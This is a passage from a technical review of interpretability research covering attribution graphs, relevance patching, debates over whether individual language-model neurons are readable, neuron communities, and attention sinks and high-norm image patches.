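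Even an accurate reconstruction can misrepresent the mechanism. Prompted with "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the small model seemed to use features for Copenhagen and Denmark that strengthened one another over many layers. The CLT hid this interaction by merging the repeated features into single early ones. In a review on Neuronpedia, Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that attribution graphs of addition show features for particular combinations of inputs but don't seem to recover the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found. Each graph also traces only one prompt, so it can show how a model computed 57 + 39 but not directly how it adds in general.

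Ameisen and colleagues treat a graph as a source of hypotheses that experiments must then test. For the pairs of features they checked, the influence the graph predicted had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablation. The predictions were fairly good for effects a few layers later but much worse for effects many layers later. The graphs are therefore useful for finding candidate steps, but a long chain of arrows should be tested before it is trusted.

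Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph also can't show why a head attends where it does. For a repeated name such as "Aunt Sally", it shows that the earlier "Sally" promotes the later one, but it leaves out the matching of "Aunt" with "Aunt", which is the interesting part of what an induction head does. This omission matters less for the Dallas prompt, because MLP features can represent the disputed step. Researchers have since extended attribution graphs to cover attention.

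Google DeepMind's interpretability team questioned whether the dictionaries were useful in practice. In 2025 it reported an attempt to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. A *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations, worked almost perfectly, even on types of prompt absent from its training data. Classifiers that used SAE features did worse on the new types. Training an SAE on chat data closed about half of the gap, and the team decided to give SAE research a lower priority. This is strong evidence against using SAEs when someone already knows what to detect and has labelled examples. Lindsey and colleagues, whose review has a DeepMind co-author, reply that probes test for a concept someone has specified, while dictionaries can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for. That is reasonable, but Dallas is not a good example of it, because anyone could have guessed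 that the model might represent Texas and trained a probe to check.

### Tracing through ordinary neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked whether circuit tracing needs a dictionary. Marks and colleagues had needed far more neurons than SAE features to explain subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons of this kind used the entries of the MLP's output vector. They instead used the values between the MLP's two matrices. The nonlinear function acts on each of these values separately, which encourages individual neurons to represent meaningful quantities during training. This effect doesn't apply to the output entries, because the second matrix mixes the values. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching from the output entries to the intermediate values was enough to make circuits about 100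 times smaller.

The other change was a better attribution rule. Simple gradient estimates of a patch's effect can be unreliable when the patch changes an activation a lot. *Integrated gradients* reduces this problem by averaging the gradient at several points between the old and new activations. Arora and colleagues used 10 points, which took 10 backward passes.

*Relevance patching* (RelP) needs only one. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, introduced it under that name, and Arora and colleagues developed it at about the same time. It runs the model normally but changes how the gradient passes backwards through each nonlinear operation:

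- attention weights count as constants;
- the number that normalisation divides by counts as a constant;
- for the function x · σ(x) in Llama's MLPs, the factor σ(x) counts as a constant;
- where a gated MLP multiplies two readings of the residual stream, the gradient is halved.

If m is the measure of interest, such as a logit difference, the score of neuron v is

score(v) = (v(x) − v(x′)) · ∂m/∂v.

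Here x is the original prompt, x′ is the contrasting one, and the derivative is computed using the changed rules. Without a contrasting prompt, v(x′) is zero.

The last rule in the list keeps credit from doubling at every gated MLP along a path. Suppose the two readings are 3 and 4, so their product is 12. The derivative with respect to the first reading is 4, which gives it a credit of 3 × 4 = 12. The second reading also gets 4 × 3 = 12, so the total is 24. The rule halves both credits, which restores the correct total of 12.

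RelP can estimate the effects of activation patching much more accurately than ordinary gradients. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with real activation patching on 100 "Mary and John" prompts. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the real effects was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for the ordinary gradient estimate. But on a public benchmark whose circuits are made of whole heads and MLPs, Arora and colleagues found that RelP had the same average error as a simple gradient method.

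With RelP, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four kinds of sentence. Arora and colleagues chose the neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each kind and tested them on 40 others. The neurons did about as well as features from SAEs trained on the MLP outputs, and using neurons adds no reconstruction error. The test ablated only MLP neurons and left the attention heads running, so the 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism.

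They then traced the Dallas question in the instruction-tuned version of the model. Using RelP, they identified 257 neurons and selected 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed especially meaningful. These fell into the same six groups as in Haiku: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The Texas group had two neurons. The labels were often approximate. For example, one neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un".

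To test the groups, Arora and colleagues multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Five of the six groups changed the top answer as their labels suggested. For example, suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. The "state" group didn't change the top answer. They also tested one neuron from the "say a capital" group, number 8079 in layer 23, on 50 questions about different cities. Changing its activation alone switched the top answer from the capital to the state on most of them.

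Finding the Texas step without a dictionary helps answer the objections to dictionaries, because the step can't then be an artifact of the dictionary. It is also unlikely to be a quirk of one model, since Haiku, Gemma and Llama come from different developers.

It is weaker evidence that neurons are the better parts to use. Selecting 23 neurons because their descriptions make sense leaves 234 unaccounted for, and Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. When they also removed connections from the subject-verb agreement circuit, they had to keep about 100,000 of them to maintain just over 80% faithfulness. They compared neurons with SAEs, not with the CLTs that Anthropic used. Ameisen and colleagues had found that CLTs gave better graphs than neurons, but they had discarded weakly active neurons and had not tried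 an attribution method like RelP on all of them. A direct comparison of neurons and CLTs would have to use the same model and attribution rule for both, and measure how well people can predict the model's behaviour from each circuit as well as how few parts the circuit needs.

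## Whether single neurons can be read

Arora and colleagues traced the Dallas question through Llama's own neurons, returning to a unit of analysis that much of the field had abandoned. The best-known reason for abandoning it was a neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 image model, that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI safety to newcomers, gives the long-standard interpretation that cats and cars had no underlying feature in common, as far as anyone could tell, and that the neuron just happened to respond to two unrelated features.

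InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, not a transformer. Its layers slide small filters across the image, and it has no attention heads or residual stream. Researchers could easily read some of its neurons, such as those that detect curves, but almost none in its last layer. *Zoom In*, a 2020 article by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, described a circuit that seemed to explain why some neurons are hard to read. In it, a feature for cars appeared to spread into a set of later neurons that otherwise detected dogs.

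Superposition offered an explanation for this. A network with too few neurons could store "car" across several dog neurons, as long as the two rarely interfered with each other, and a later layer could recover "car" from the combination. This was discouraging for analysts. If a network pairs things merely because they don't interfere, knowing that a neuron responds to cats gives almost no clue to what else it responds to.

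Early results on language models also suggested that most single neurons are hard to interpret. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started used GPT-4 to write short explanations of the 307,000 neurons in a version of GPT-2. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reports that the explanation captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity for only 5,203 of them, or 1.7%. Researchers at Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding. They had rated neurons in a one-layer model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron got 0, which meant that the rater could form no hypothesis about it. Many researchers then turned to sparse autoencoders.

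### Cammarata's rereading of the evidence

Cammarata now works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup, and argues in the October 2026 essay that the field misread these cases. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article about the essay, the new explanation is that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Such an explanation is easy to propose after the fact, but this one can be tested. If it is right, the neuron should also respond to V shapes on other objects, and respond less to a cat or car photographed from an angle that hides the V.

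The argument about the car-and-dog circuit is better. If the network were storing "car" among the dog neurons, a later part of the network would have to recover it, and Cammarata reports that none does. Cammarata never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example. A lot of later work therefore relied on a single circuit in which this necessary step was missing.

Cammarata attributes InceptionV1's unreadable last layer to its architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and to weak tools, which made them look worse than they were. Cammarata retrained the model with newer design changes that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, so that one neuron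 responded to many kinds of car where a larger version had a separate neuron for each. If a shortage of neurons led to superposition, the small versions should instead have had the most arbitrary mixtures.

This experiment is good evidence that a shortage of neurons didn't make the last layer unreadable, since readability depended on the architecture and hardly at all on the number of neurons. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have to keep track of far more than the 1,000 categories into which InceptionV1 sorts photographs. The judgment that the neurons are "easy to interpret" is also largely Cammarata's own, although anyone can browse them online.

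For the mixed neurons that remain, Cammarata proposes *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects, and then things related to those, during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The first and last triggers are related through "diy", though someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic.

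People can find a link between almost any two things, so a plausible story about a fully trained neuron proves little. Cammarata's better evidence comes from tracking neurons during training, because if "diy" appears as a trigger partway through, the analyst did not invent the connection. Cammarata followed the least legible neurons in a retrained copy of the original InceptionV1 and found that they too were coming to respond to neighbouring concepts. A stricter test would check whether raters could tell real pairs of triggers from shuffled ones.

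### What the 90% figure counts

Based on preliminary audits of the open-weight language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata reports that roughly 90% of its "neuron poles" have one main function, often with smaller related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

Poles exist because the MLPs in these models are gated. If x is the vector that the MLP reads, the activation of neuron j is

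a_j = SiLU(g_j · x) × (u_j · x),

and the neuron adds a_j · w_j to the residual stream. The function SiLU(z) = z · σ(z) is close to zero when z is very negative, so the first reading acts as a gate. The second reading can be positive or negative, which means that an active neuron may either add its output vector w_j or subtract it. Each sign is a pole. Counting poles is reasonable because adding and subtracting a vector have opposite effects. It also makes the result look somewhat cleaner, since a neuron whose two poles do unrelated jobs counts as two clean poles and not as one mixed neuron.

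Cammarata warns that the number depends on the layer, on what the auditor counts as one thing (similar idioms in two languages could be one job or two), and above all on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it. A neuron for Donald Trump fires weakly for MAGA hats and for people around him. One for the *Titanic* fires weakly for other voyages and for steam engines. Including weak activations mostly adds related things to the list, and Cammarata finds that it seldom makes a neuron unreadable. The audit tool can also make a neuron seem less coherent than it is. It assigned unrelated jobs to the *Titanic* neuron because it checked only the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. In small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, counting only strong activations. Cammarata included a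 single score because early reviewers felt lost without one, but advises against relying on it too heavily.

The rise from 1.7% in 2023 to 90% in 2026 therefore doesn't measure progress, because the two studies used different criteria, models and tools. The OpenAI project tested whether a short explanation predicted a neuron's activity, while Cammarata asks whether the neuron has one main function.

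In the debate since October, people have often conflated three claims: that a model relies on only a few of its neurons at a time, that a short description can capture what a neuron does, and that people can now understand the network. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

### How many neurons a prediction needs

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, in November 2026. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which each layer's MLP consists of many smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. For every token, the researchers kept the most strongly activated neurons in each layer and set the rest to zero. Removing the weakest 92.2% raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

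They call this effect modest, and it is for such a large cut. If the original loss is 2 nats per token, a 2.9% rise adds 0.058 nats, which lowers the geometric average probability of the correct token by about 6%. That could matter for text where one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, turned the test around. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Six were mixtures of experts, and the other 17 were *dense*, meaning that every token passes through the whole MLP. The smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons on each token, and the largest only 21.5%. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it had to keep was about 20 times as high. The number rose with size in all four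 dense families:

| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Whether larger models are "sparser" thus depends on whether one measures the share of neurons or the number. The number matters to an analyst who has to read the neurons, and 286,000 for one token is far more than a person can inspect. Circuits for a single behaviour are much smaller, such as the one of about 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement in Llama, because they have to explain only one contrast and not the whole prediction. A better way of choosing neurons might also reduce the counts, since a strongly activated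 neuron isn't always influential.

inneratom-ai also found that the 92.2% figure flatters the Goodfire model. Besides the experts that the router picks, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and the test left it alone. With the shared expert included, the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model could stay within the same loss with 12%. That is still sparse, and sparser than any of the Gemma models.

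In a mixture-of-experts model, the router can make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends only numbers to an expert, that expert's neurons will seem to respond only to numbers, even if they would also respond to other tokens. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. Goodfire's model may be different, because its router depends much less on which token it is handling, but inneratom-ai has not yet run the check on that model.

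This does not contradict Cammarata's 90% figure, despite the post's title, because a model could use 286,000 neurons per token even if each had a single clear function. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% figure.

### How well a description predicts a neuron

Tigges and colleagues define a neuron's role primarily by what it does in the network, and only secondarily by how similar the texts that activate it are. For each strong activation, they trace which earlier neurons caused it and how it affected later neurons. They then cluster these small circuits into *modes*. Most neurons have a single mode, or one whose effects far outweigh those of the others. One neuron, for example, responds to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but report that these have few modes.

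This choice of definition probably explains much of the disagreement with other recent work. *NeuronScope* (2026), which studied three open models, starts from the observation that many neurons fire on several patterns with distinct meanings, and uses a team of language models to separate those patterns. But two patterns with quite different meanings can have the same function if later neurons use the activation in the same way.

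To test whether the modes can be put into words, Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions, which they checked in three ways:

- *Detection.* A judge model read the description and had to say whether the neuron would fire in a given passage, with random text for comparison. It was right 95% of the time.
- *Simulation.* A model used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token, in passages where it fires strongly. The researchers ablated the neuron and put these predictions in its place. This recovered 73% of the damage that it was possible to restore.
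- *Synthesis.* From the description, a model wrote text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token corpus.

Detection is the easiest of these tests to pass. A judge who believed that the Colorado neuron responded to American geography in general could still distinguish its examples from random text, because few random passages mention American geography. Passages about Utah and Wyoming would be harder to rule out. Simulation is more demanding because it replaces the neuron's activations in the model with ones predicted from the description. If ablating a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of this was recoverable, a typical description would recover about 0.006. Synthesis guards against descriptions that fit the known examples but miss what they have in common.

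Both the simulation test and the researchers' account of what neurons do concentrate on strong activations, roughly those above a neuron's 97th percentile or below its 3rd. The researchers justify this focus by showing that neurons have most of their influence in these ranges. The combined effect of the weaker activations is less clear. The 73% also applies to one neuron at a time. Replacing thousands of neurons with their descriptions at once might not recover 73% of the damage, because errors in each description would carry over to the next. Such errors also hampered ARC's attempt to explain its 432-parameter network.

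Goodfire has a commercial stake in the claim that neurons can be described, so independent support for it is useful. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide such support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They worked in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, whose 2023 paper had helped to turn the field away from neurons.

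Shone and Dunlap examined what each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds to the model's output, as well as what makes it fire. To read the output vectors, they used the Jacobian lens, a method for finding which words a vector inside the model promotes. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 promotes the token "John" both in a passage about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and in one about the Gospel writer John. It does so through the negative direction of its output vector. Judged only by the passages it fires on, the neuron would seem polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated concepts. An earlier automated description, based on when the neuron fires, doesn't mention "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

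They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This answers a separate worry that each layer might use its own code, which would make a label learned in one layer useless in the next.

However, neurons more easily count as readable when they are judged by their output. The label "promotes John" is accurate, but it would also fit a neuron that contributes to many facts with nothing in common except a name. To explain why the model produced "John", an analyst still has to find out what made the neuron fire.

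In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons for practical tasks. Neurons chosen by their inputs and outputs generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Google DeepMind's team had found a similar gap for sparse autoencoders. In steering, adding the neurons' output vectors changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models. These are respectable results for a tool that needs no training or labels, and they would be hard to get if the neuron descriptions were mostly wrong.

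### Facts and computations that many neurons share

Even if every neuron has a clear role, a model may depend little on any one of them. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make Llama get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. On the superposition view, they would mostly represent unrelated things, which would make the fact hard to read. Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are distributed across neurons but still readable.

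A network can store more facts than it has neurons by using combinations of neurons. Twenty neurons that are each either on or off have about a million possible combinations. If each neuron stands for something like "a biblical name" or "an author", a combination can identify one fact while every neuron keeps its own meaning. This resembles the voting that Nikankin and colleagues described for sums. But the analyst then has to explain combinations, and their number grows much faster than the number of neurons.

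Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for combinations that recur. On ten million prompts, they estimated which neurons in Llama 3.1 8B mattered most for the next token. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than chance would predict, and split the resulting network into groups of up to 128 neurons. A group passed on a new prompt if removing it changed the prediction a lot, and if the prediction survived when the group stayed and the other MLP neurons in the same layers went. (A few neurons that are important on more than a fifth of all prompts always stayed.)

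One group of six neurons, in six layers, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", Llama normally predicts "essential", but without the six neurons it predicts "crucial". Shilov and colleagues measured such changes with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. On prompts ending in "an", removing the group gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons gave a divergence near zero. When they kept the six neurons and four of the always-important ones, and removed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the divergence was 0.053.

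The six neurons can compensate for one another. On prompts where the group passed both tests, removing any one of them had practically no effect, even the one that can produce most of the group's effect alone. An analyst who ablated neurons one at a time would have dismissed all six. Other groups lack this redundancy. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

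The method found a group that explained at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for random groups. The method's rate fell to 3.3% when the same group had to explain at least 12 layers. Many of the groups do fairly simple things. A language model sorted a subset by function and put 42.3% under common phrases, 19.5% under suppressing particular words, and only 3.7% under retrieval and computation. Shilov and colleagues warn that these labels may be inaccurate.

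The 10.3% isn't an upper limit. The method covers only the last token of the prompt, so it can't find groups of neurons that span several positions. It also assigns each neuron to a single group at each level of detail, although a neuron may take part in several mechanisms. The result is still the most direct evidence yet of how well readable neurons can be grouped into reusable parts, and it leaves about nine in ten prompts without even a partial explanation.

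### Superposition in the residual stream, and other units

Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, and they all write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. Their output vectors can't all be at right angles, so some interference is unavoidable however clean the neurons are. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that something like superposition happens in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greatest, but not among the neurons. If it happened everywhere, the interference would create too much noise, and the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit of compression. This fits the useless link from "IN" to "utions" in the one-layer model, which arose because millions of connections had to share a narrow stream. Readable neurons therefore do not make dictionaries obsolete, since an analyst may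 still want to know what the stream itself represents.

Linsefors's remaining argument comes from *parameter decomposition*, which takes apart the weights instead of the activations. In general, these methods write a weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

W ≈ Σ u_c · v_cᵀ, summed over pieces c,

where each piece reads one direction, v_c, and writes one direction, u_c. Training then looks for pieces such that the model needs as few of them as possible on any given input. Unlike a sparse autoencoder's features, these pieces are parts of the computation itself. They needn't line up with neurons. One could cover several neurons that always work together, or part of a neuron with two jobs.

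Counting the working pieces that a decomposition finds gives a rough check on superposition. If a network packed many separate computations into each neuron, there should be more pieces than neurons. Linsefors reports that Goodfire's VPD method found fewer pieces than neurons. This suggests that the network doesn't pack computations this way, but the inference depends on VPD finding all the pieces. A method that rewards using few pieces might merge or miss the rare ones.

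Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) also work with the weights, but divide each neuron further. They project a neuron's weights onto the vocabulary to get a score for every token. In neurons with one coherent concept, a few tokens score extremely high and the rest cluster near zero, a pattern called high *kurtosis*. Their method, ROTATE, searches for directions within the neuron's weights that maximize kurtosis, without running the model on any text. They tested the resulting "vocabulary channels" on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. If most neurons had a single job, splitting them should gain little, so comparing the channels with Goodfire's modes on the same neurons would be informative.

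### From readable neurons to an understood network

Critics of Cammarata's essay mostly object to its third claim, that people can now understand the network. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of ARC estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay makes the field look further along than it is. It is unclear what the 0.01% is a percentage of, so it seems best read as an expression of scale. But Hilton's standard is the strict one in *AlgZoo*, deducing a network's accuracy from its weights. Hilton complains there that ambitious researchers have put too little effort into "fully understanding slightly complex models" compared with partially understanding enormously complex ones. By that standard, labeling 90% of the neurons would be a start, as listing an engine's parts is a start on explaining it, so Hilton's figure and Cammarata's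 can both be about right.

Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. The first criticism was fair in October, when the evidence on language models was preliminary audits, but it is less fair now that Tigges and colleagues and Shone and Dunlap have published experiments. The second is harder to answer, because describing neurons one at a time does not explain how induction heads produce a pointer in the "Mary and John" task or how Llama carries a 1, and the argument about neurons does not cover attention heads at all.

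Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said the work was interesting but did not significantly change the big picture of interpretability. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports his sharper objection that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. Cammarata agrees that some admirers have gone too far, and considers it an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

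The choice of text also matters. testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that one purpose of analysing models' internals was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations, including ones unlike the training data. A description that predicts a neuron well on ordinary text may fail in such situations. The Colorado neuron's tornado mode is harmless but rare, so an analyst whose sample contained no mention of tornadoes would have labelled the neuron "Colorado" and found no errors.

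## Attention sinks and high-norm image patches

When nothing in the text matches, an induction head attends to the first token and adds very little. Many other heads in language models do the same. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that Llama 3.1 405B puts almost 80% of its attention on the first token of a typical prompt. That token is usually a start-of-text marker, which is the same in every prompt and so carries no information about the text that follows. Researchers call a token an *attention sink* if it attracts far more attention than its content seems to justify.

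In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that about 2% of patches in DINOv2, an open-weight image model from Meta, end up with vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These *high-norm patches* mostly lie in uniform background, where each patch looks much like its neighbours. Like attention sinks in language models, they attract attention, which leaves bright specks in attention maps that would otherwise outline the main object.

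Researchers now understand how attention sinks and high-norm image patches arise well enough to move them, remove them and build models without them, but agree less about what purpose they serve.

### Why a head needs somewhere harmless to attend

The step that turns a head's scores into attention weights is called *softmax*, and it makes the weights sum to one even when no token is useful. Suppose a head can attend to 100 tokens:

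| Scores | Weight on the first token | Weight on a matching token | Weight on all the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 tokens score 0 | 1% | no match | 99% |
| The first token scores 8, the rest 0 | 96.8% | no match | 3.2% |
| The first token scores 8, a match 12, the rest 0 | 1.8% | 98.1% | 0.06% |

In the first row, the head adds an average of 100 irrelevant vectors to the residual stream. In the second, it adds almost nothing if what it copies from the first token is close to zero. In the third, it works normally. A high score for the first token therefore keeps the head inactive by default, but a good match can override this.

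Barbero and colleagues describe a real head of this kind in the first layer of Gemma 7B. It attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and to the start marker otherwise. Of the vectors they plotted, the one the head copies from the start marker is the shortest and the one from the apostrophe is the longest.

While trying to make models handle endless text, Xiao, Tian and colleagues found that the first tokens matter (*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, 2023). When they kept only the latest 1,024 tokens to save memory, the perplexity of Llama-2-13B (roughly, the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between) rose to 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, it was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly mattered. The table shows why dropping them raises perplexity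 so much. If we delete the first token in the second row, the weight on the other 99 tokens jumps from 3.2% to 100%, and a head that had written almost nothing now writes at full strength.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) considers a simple task in which a model must output the average of earlier tokens at a trigger and zero everywhere else. It proves that any one-layer softmax model that does this almost perfectly must put nearly all its attention on a fixed token whenever there is no trigger. Models whose attention weights needn't sum to one learned the task without a sink. However, softmax may not be the only cause of such patterns. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar concentration on the first token in Mamba, a non-transformer model without softmax attention, though the result relies on an analogue of attention weights.

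### How the model marks the first token

A head can give the first token a high score on every prompt only if that token's vector is similar on every prompt. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few enormous values in the residual stream make the token recognisable. In LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence produces up to four of these *massive activations* among roughly 40,000 values. The largest is about 2,600, while the median is 0.2. They always occupy the same two entries of the vector, and they appear at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

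Setting these four numbers to zero cut the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69% to 37% and made its perplexity too large to compute. Setting them to their average values had almost no effect. The model needs these numbers, but they are constants, so this is an extreme case of the trouble with ablating by zeros.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how the constants arise and lead to sinks in Llama and Qwen models:

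1. The first token can attend only to itself, so each early attention layer applies a fixed matrix to it, whatever text follows. This pushes its vector towards a particular direction, s.
2. An early gated MLP amplifies that direction. In the neurons responsible, the two readings of the input, x, are nearly parallel, so their product is close to a square, λ · (s · x)², with a very large λ.
3. The residual stream carries the resulting values through the middle layers, until one or more late layers cancel them by adding their opposites.
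4. Before each attention layer, the model normalises the vector by dividing it by its length, and the massive entries swamp everything else.
5. The head therefore reads almost the same vector at every marked token, and its query-key matrix can learn to give that vector a high score.

A numerical example illustrates the fourth step. If all 4,096 entries of a vector are about 0.2, normalisation turns each of them into about 1. If two of the entries are instead 2,557 and −1,507, their average values in LLaMA2-7B, normalisation turns those two into about 55 and −32 and every other entry into about 0.004. The heads' input then contains almost nothing about the word at that position.

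Whether a token produces massive activations depends much more on its position than on which word it is. In each of the seven models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues checked, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced them when placed first. Full stops and line breaks can also produce them later in the text because early heads make these tokens attend mainly to themselves, much as the first token can attend only to itself. *House of Cards* (2024) reports an exception in Mistral-7B, where the first delimiter has the massive activations unless the text begins with a start marker. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, have since narrowed the trigger to a single entry in the MLP's input, whose index is fixed in each model.

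Massive activations are not the only way to make a sink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a series of models with 7 billion parameters. Adding a second normalisation after each block reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but the share of heads with a sink fell only from 46.0% to 44.7%.

### The neurons behind high-norm patches

An image has no natural first patch, and every patch in a vision transformer can attend to every other, but a few neurons still play much the same role as in language models. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) studied OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of the image-and-text model CLIP. High-norm patches appeared after the MLP in layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active on them. The researchers searched the layers before layer 6 for the neurons with the highest average activation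 at the positions where high-norm patches later appear, and called them *register neurons*.

They then took each register neuron's highest activation, copied it to a patch of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The high norm and the attention both moved to the chosen patch. They could arrange the high-norm patches in the shape of a heart. Random neurons had no such effect, even with activations copied from the register neurons. Jiang and colleagues got similar results in DINOv2. When they zeroed the register neurons instead of moving their activations, OpenCLIP's accuracy at classifying photographs fell by about 20%.

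Register neurons also show the risk of labeling neurons by what activates them. Someone who looked only at the patches where they fire would probably call them detectors of plain background. That label would predict their activity fairly well but would not describe their function. This is a good argument for defining a neuron's role by its effects, as Tigges and colleagues do.

### What the sinks are for

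Darcet and colleagues proposed that large vision models use high-norm patches as memory. They trained simple classifiers on the vector of a single patch. A classifier could identify the type of aircraft in a photograph 79.1% of the time from a high-norm patch, compared with 17.1% from an ordinary patch. But high-norm patches were worse for predicting the patch's position in the image (22.8% against 41.7%). The results suggested that the model discarded the patch's own content and stored information about the whole image there.

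Sun, Chen and colleagues disagreed, arguing that such tokens serve as constants, as in language models. They tested versions of DINOv2 with *registers*, extra tokens that Darcet and colleagues had added to take over the role of the high-norm patches. They replaced every register's vector, in every layer, with its average over 10,000 images. This removed any information about the current image from the registers, but the largest model classified 87.0% of images correctly both before and after the change.

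For classification, the replacement result is stronger evidence than the probe because it tests whether the model needs the information, not just whether the information is present. But other tasks might use the stored information, and registers may not behave exactly like the patches they replaced. Jiang and colleagues found that one artificial token could reproduce most of the effect of four trained registers on other tokens, with a cosine similarity of 0.83, which leaves some room for a second function.

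Researchers debate why heads in language models need to switch off so often. Barbero and colleagues argue that it prevents *over-mixing*. Every attention layer blends information from different tokens, and after many layers their vectors could become too alike to be useful. If sinks slow this down, larger models and models trained on longer texts should have more of them. In the Llama 3.1 family, 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model give the first token more than 80% of their attention on average, compared with 73% at 70 billion parameters and 78% at 405 billion. The researchers also trained small models, and found almost no sinks in those trained on 128-token texts but many in those trained on longer texts.

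They also changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B, and the change affected other tokens' vectors much more when the prompt had no start marker. This test is less convincing, because leaving out the marker can break a model in other ways. In small models they had trained with the marker always first, removing it raised the loss from 2.7 to about 7.6.

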